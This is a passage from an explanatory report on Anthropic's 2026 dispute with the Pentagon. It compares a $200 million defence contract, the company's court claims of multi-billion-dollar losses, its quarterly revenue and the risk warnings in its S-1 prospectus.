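These contacts have kept Anthropic in touch with agencies that might buy from it later, but may have earned it little money so far. According to the evidence before Lin, the company committed substantial resources to securing critical software "at no cost to national security customers". The amount the intelligence agencies pay for Claude is not public. The designation covers the NSA and the department's other intelligence agencies, but not the Central Intelligence Agency, which is separate from the department.

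### The losses in proportion

The $200 million agreement was small for a company of Anthropic's size. Spread evenly over two years, its ceiling comes to $25 million a quarter. That is about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which Fortune reported in November as $17 billion, citing a securities filing of 2 November.

Anthropic gave the courts far larger figures. It told Lin that if all the measures stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the department, and its total 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars". It told the court in Washington that contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, or even billions, were at risk.

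Most of the gap comes from what each figure covers. The $200 million agreement was one direct contract. The court claims also included sales through contractors, sales to civilian agencies, and business with any company that worked for the military. That last group is very large and includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all signed the classified-network agreements in May and have deals with Anthropic. Amazon and Google are also among its largest shareholders. Had Hegseth enforced his order against "any commercial activity", these companies would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In that case, a loss of several billion dollars is quite plausible.

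Amodei could reassure customers in March while his company warned judges of huge losses because he was describing only the designation, as the department's letter worded it. The company's court claims described what would happen if the wider directives also stood, and Lin stopped those directives within a month.

The growth rates that Fortune reported imply that Anthropic's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when it sued. Losing a few billion dollars over the year would have looked much more serious then than it does compared with a single quarter's revenue of $17 billion.

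The dispute did not cripple Anthropic, whose revenue rose by about 47% from the second quarter to the third while the Section 4713 designation was in force. But revenue might have risen faster without the dispute, and Lin's injunction protected the company from the broader measures for most of that time. Anthropic also reported an operating loss for the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

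### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to describe the dispute to investors in the prospectus for its planned first public sale of shares. In a version that Reuters saw by 2 October, it warned that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of Trump's order and the designation. "Material" means large enough to matter to an investor.

Anthropic filed its public prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. In it, the company warns that the fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy, or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warns that its public positions could lead to worse treatment in government contracts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic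 IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

These warnings are weak evidence of actual losses. Companies list many things that might go wrong, partly so that investors can't later accuse them of hiding a danger. Anthropic's list includes the possible end of humanity. None of the three news reports on the prospectus gives a figure for what the designation has already cost the company. The warning about customers demanding extra protection is more informative than most, because that cost could continue even if Anthropic wins in court. A buyer who has seen the government suddenly ban a supplier may still want a cheap way out of the contract.

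Anthropic's share of contractors' work for the department is still directly at risk, as are any contracts the department might have signed with the company. Anthropic has not published a figure for either. A loss of $1 billion a year would be about 1.5% of its annual revenue at the third quarter's pace.
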